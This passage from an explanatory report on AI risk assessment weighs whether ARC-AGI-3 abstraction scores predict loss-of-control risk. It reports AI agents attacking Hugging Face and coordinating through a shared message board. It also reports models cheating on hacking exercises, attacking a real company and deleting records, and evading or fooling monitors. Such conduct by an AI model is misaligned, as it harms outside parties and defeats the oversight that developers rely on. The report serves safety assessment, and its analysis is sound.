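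The exercises that no model had solved are not necessarily the impossible ones. The designers' estimate that 30–40% were impossible implies at least 269 of the 898 exercises, but only 198 had never been solved. Either the estimate is too high or models produced some correct flags by routes that the instructions didn't allow. Still, the direction of the result agrees with the other evidence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found that its models had concluded that some tasks were impossible, and that this appeared to have motivated them to cheat.

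### No agent has stayed independent

Agents have repeatedly crossed boundaries that their developers expected to hold, mostly with methods already known to people and models. By Bouke's account, none of the incidents in his audit ended with an agent that had its own computers, paid for them and kept running against its operator's wishes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI throughout to run their models, and the most important of these agents disappeared when their runs ended. By this report's definitions, these were loss-of-control incidents but not losses of control.

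Information lasted longest. After 13 July, another wave of agents found the Hugging Face attackers' message board and adopted their method of signing messages, although many of the agents that had built the board were gone. The group's methods did not depend on any single agent surviving. If an operator ends the runs but leaves the notes in place, the next agents may start where the previous ones stopped.

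Slow detection gave agents extra time without any effort on their part. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected this 54 days later and disclosed it after another six weeks. Nobody has reported that the agent was trying to remain there, but an agent that was would have had nearly two months before its developer noticed.

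This record is only limited evidence that agents couldn't stay independent, because nobody has shown that they tried. The agents at OpenAI were working toward a passing score, and most of them had no reason to keep running after they got one. The record is also incomplete. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported in September that volunteers were still finding new sites where agents had gathered, and an agent that had settled somewhere quietly would be among the last to be found.

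## How much weight an abstraction score deserves in a risk assessment

Some of the models behind these incidents also have official ARC-AGI-3 scores, so an assessor can compare how each one handled unfamiliar games with what it did when a task went wrong. All the scores in the table come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. The Astra entry comes from a simulation, and the others describe real systems.

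| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | What it did outside its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Attacked a real company in four runs of one exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | An early version broke into an outsider's system |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Powered about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Attacked forbidden targets in 29.2% of simulated runs |
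| OpenAI's internal research model | None published | Powered about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack |

A low score did not rule out an incident. Opus 4.7 could hardly play the games, yet Anthropic reports that it downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

The weakness that kept Opus 4.7's score down may also have contributed to its attack on a real company during a hacking exercise. When ARC Prize studied the model's games, it found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was false. In the hacking exercise, the model found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This parallel is a reason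 to doubt that misreading a situation makes an agent safer, though it doesn't prove that the two behaviours have a common cause.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had also misread its situation. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, failed to quit because of a fault in the setup, and then broke into a machine it believed was part of the exercise. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the model was "fundamentally confused about what is happening".

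### What the comparison can't show

Defenders of the inability argument can accept every row of the table, because none of these agents went on operating outside human control. The agents' environments were also unusually permissive. Anthropic's models had no cyber safeguards, and they had been told they had no internet access but were connected by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames a failure of operational security as well as the models' behaviour.

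Five models are too few to reveal a trend, and they were included in the table because they had incidents. Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven runs. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity, but most of those runs probably never gave the model a similar opportunity. A model with no known incidents may just have been better isolated. The Opus 4.6 row also pairs the released model's score with an incident caused by an earlier version.

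General capability also tends to rise with the abstraction score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easier challenges in one of its hacking tests rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra. If Astra did more damage than Sol in the real world, we couldn't tell from the table whether better adaptation or better hacking was responsible.

The UK AI Security Institute avoided the selection problem by giving every model the same tasks when it measured how often models cheat in hacking exercises. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs, Sol in 12.6% and Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score is about 18 times GPT-5.5's, but if each model had about 475 runs, as GPT-5.4 did, chance could explain the difference between their cheating rates. On this evidence, an abstraction score is of little help in predicting how often a model will break the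 rules.

### Two simulations that rank Sol and Astra differently

In September 2026, the UK institute AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra without the classifiers OpenAI uses to block hacking.

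A completed attack takes both willingness and ability, the a and b in Bouke's formula, so Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which was eight times Sol's, isn't enough to show that adaptability made it more dangerous. The two models' completion rates don't show how much of the difference between them came from ability and how much from willingness. If, hypothetically, both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, and the whole difference would be one of ability. If Astra also made more attempts, some of the difference would come from its behaviour.

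OpenAI got the opposite ranking when it simulated its own staff's coding tasks, and it describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol over 54,218 tasks, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000. However, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

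Both results may be right. The institute measured hacking with safeguards removed, while OpenAI measured office work. OpenAI was also judging its own product. As Socket notes, good behaviour in the settings OpenAI tested doesn't show that Astra will respect its limits everywhere. An assessor should give more weight to the simulation closer to the planned use.

### How far a low score lowers the risk

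Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much a low score should change a risk estimate. In an example with invented numbers, an assessor starts by giving a system a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it could cause a loss of control in its planned deployment. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. If 95% of the harmless systems score low, 855 of them do.

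If half of the dangerous systems score low too, there are 50 of them among 905 low scorers. The chance that a low-scoring system is dangerous is then

50 / (50 + 855) ≈ 5.5%.

If only one dangerous system in twenty scores low, the chance is

5 / (5 + 855) ≈ 0.6%.

In general, if p is the starting probability, d the share of dangerous systems that score low and h the share of harmless systems that do,

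P(dangerous | low score) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)h].

The table also gives the result for a high score.

| Dangerous systems that score low (invented) | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |

In the top row, dangerous and harmless systems fail the test equally often, so the result doesn't change the risk estimate. Most of the dispute over the inability argument is about which row is most accurate.

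Defenders would choose the bottom row, because they think a system has to solve new problems to escape control. Critics expect d to be much larger, since practice, repeated attempts and human helpers can all replace insight. Both sides can cite Anthropic's account of the incident with Claude Mythos 5. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, and it looked for money to buy one but found none. It then found a free provider with looser requirements and carried on. Defenders can point to the failed search for money as evidence that resources are hard to get. Critics can reply that the model still got past the obstacle by switching providers, as anyone would.

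Nobody can measure d directly. No AI system is known to have caused a loss of control, so assessors have no group of dangerous systems whose scores they could count. The incidents can't substitute for such a group, because overstepping limits when someone has left a network open is much easier than causing a loss of control.

An assessor can still reduce d by testing properly. A poor harness gives capable models low scores, as OpenAI found with Sol, so dangerous systems end up among those that appear safe.

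A second test may help less than it appears to. Suppose the assessor adds an obstacle test on which half of the dangerous systems and 95% of the harmless ones do badly. If the two results are independent within each group, about 25 dangerous systems and 812 harmless ones do badly on both, so the chance that a system with two low scores is dangerous is 3%, down from 5.5% after one. If the same systems do badly on both, perhaps because the tester used the same weak harness, the second result adds no information and the chance stays at 5.5%.

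The acceptable chance that an agent is dangerous depends on the harm it could cause. An operator worried about a damaged database might accept a 5.5% chance, but even 0.6% is alarming if the harm is permanent loss of control over AI.

### Whether a high score should raise alarm

The 53% and 68% in the last column of the table depend on the assumption that only 5% of harmless systems score high. That assumption made sense in the spring of 2026, when leading models scored below 1%, but by the autumn several had passed 97%. If 80% of harmless systems and 95% of dangerous ones scored high, a high score would raise the chance of danger only from 10% to about 12%.

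An abstraction score also doesn't measure a model's willingness to take harmful actions. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox when allowed to run its own code while playing. Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident suggests that willingness can differ between models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In every such case, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the lower rate may not hold on real systems.

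If a model scores high, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks fluid intelligence. The developer then has to base the case for safety on something else, such as restricted access or evidence about the model's behaviour. A high score is therefore a good reason to check permissions and run obstacle tests, but not to declare an emergency.

A low score gives an assessor little warning that a model may soon score highly. ARC Prize found that success in the games was close to all or nothing, because a leading model that understood how a game worked usually needed about as few actions as a person. A model can therefore go from failing a game to playing it well without a long stage of playing it badly.

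### Strange intelligence and the limits of one test

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, which people often assume when they draw large conclusions from one test. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system can do well with some kinds of goal and environment and badly with others. To get a single number, someone must decide how much each kind counts, and another person could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number.

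Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "strange intelligence" to mean a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program that normally recognises such objects gets it wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack intelligence, whereas critics have taken the errors as proof that the program understands nothing. They conclude that neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can infer a system's general ability from one kind of task, whether it fails bizarrely or succeeds.

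Readers can easily make both mistakes with ARC-AGI-3 because it compares models with people. A person who quickly learns an unfamiliar game can probably also find a way round a broken ticket machine, because they have years of experience with both games and machines. A model may have one ability without the other. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% but might still make some progress on an unfamiliar server, and Astra's 62.7% doesn't show that it could outwit a security team.

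This argument shows that a score on one task can't prove anything about another, but performance on the two may still be related. Astra beat Sol at both games and hacking, so an assessor who knew only the game scores would have guessed the hacking result correctly. A score is weak statistical evidence, as in the Bayesian example.

Strange intelligence doesn't refute the inability argument. A system with strange gaps in its abilities might lack one that every route to loss of control requires, and its copies would lack it too. But anyone defending the argument on these grounds has to show which ability is missing, and an average score over a set of games can't show that.

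### What safety frameworks use instead

None of the best-known safety frameworks sets a danger threshold as a score on ARC-AGI. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a research area, without a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol "High" for biological and chemical weapons and for cybersecurity, but below "High" for AI that improves AI. OpenAI restricted Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, in July 2026 because of its capabilities in biology and hacking.

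OpenAI reached its decision about Astra in the same way. It explains that it gave the model its highest cyber rating, "Critical", after the model found unknown flaws in well-defended software and combined them into working attacks. Demonstrations like these are slower and more expensive than puzzles, but they test steps that an escaping system might take.

Anthropic's risk reports argue from several kinds of evidence. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview warns that the model, like Opus 4.6, sometimes takes concerning actions to work around obstacles, and that skill in software and cybersecurity makes the new model better at working around restrictions. Anthropic was worried about how Opus 4.6 handled obstacles at work even though that model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, failing nearly every game. In an outside review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage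 by Opus 4.6, mostly presented its evidence clearly but argued weakly in several places.

Results on abstraction puzzles might still affect a risk assessment indirectly, through an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview uses such an index, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If an index like this includes abstraction puzzles, they have a small influence on the total.

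The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The company has also tested whether models can recognise their situation and act without a monitor noticing. The European Union's code of practice names loss of control as a risk that developers of the most advanced models must assess. It lists learning new tasks adaptively among the capabilities to consider, alongside autonomy, evading oversight and self-replication, but doesn't prescribe a puzzle test to measure it. A developer could offer an abstraction score as part of the evidence but would still have to cover the other capabilities.

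*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to build a single score for the risk of losing control. It uses 29 tasks to rate 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three ratings. The score is low if any one rating is low, so a capable model with no misaligned motive gets a low score. The capability rating covers autonomy, hacking and weapons, but does not measure abstraction separately.

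Huang and colleagues then placed the models in 20 kinds of simulated risk scenario, with 20 cases of each. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to evasion of the monitor. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because a case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful goal and evaded the monitor, and the score already measures two similar things. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for only about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

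Developers have also begun to test models in the situation that caused trouble in 2026. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not predict behaviour as bad as Mythos 5's, and it has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation modelled on the Hugging Face attack.

### Combining the evidence

An assessor who has to decide about a particular system can combine the different kinds of evidence in this order.

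1. Write out the easiest route to loss of control and mark the steps that the system supposedly can't complete.
2. List the system's permissions, accounts and tools, and cross out every obstacle that they already remove.
3. Ask the developer whether training covered the remaining obstacles.
4. Test the system on those obstacles and on some that training didn't cover, in the best harness available. Allow as many failed attempts as the real setting would.
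5. Find out who would notice a failed attempt, how soon, and what they could do about it.
6. Compare the results with the abstraction score. If they disagree, rely on the obstacle tests and look for the reason.
7. Write down which claim the decision depends on and what would make it out of date, such as a new model, harness or permission.

Suppose the company with the customer records wants its agent to run unsupervised overnight, and the agent's model scored 2% on ARC-AGI-3 (the details are invented). The agent's cloud account has a payment card, so it can rent more servers without an identity check. In tests, it got past 30 of 100 unfamiliar obstacles. Nobody reads its error logs until morning. The 2% score hardly matters here, because the agent can pay for servers and fail all night without anyone noticing. Removing the card and sending an alert after three refused logins would reduce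 the risk more than a lower score would.

Assessors should be somewhat sceptical of the fifth step. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Assessors should therefore ask how the monitors performed in tests.

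Several mistakes can spoil the procedure even when every test is sound.

- Comparing scores from different harnesses. The Next Web acknowledges that its own coverage of Astra's launch did this. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.
- Using the score of a released model as evidence about an earlier version, or about an internal model that has no score.
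- Treating a clean record as proof of inability. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and the company's first review missed it, as The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports.
- Renewing an old conclusion without repeating the tests after someone has given the agent a better memory or wider permissions.
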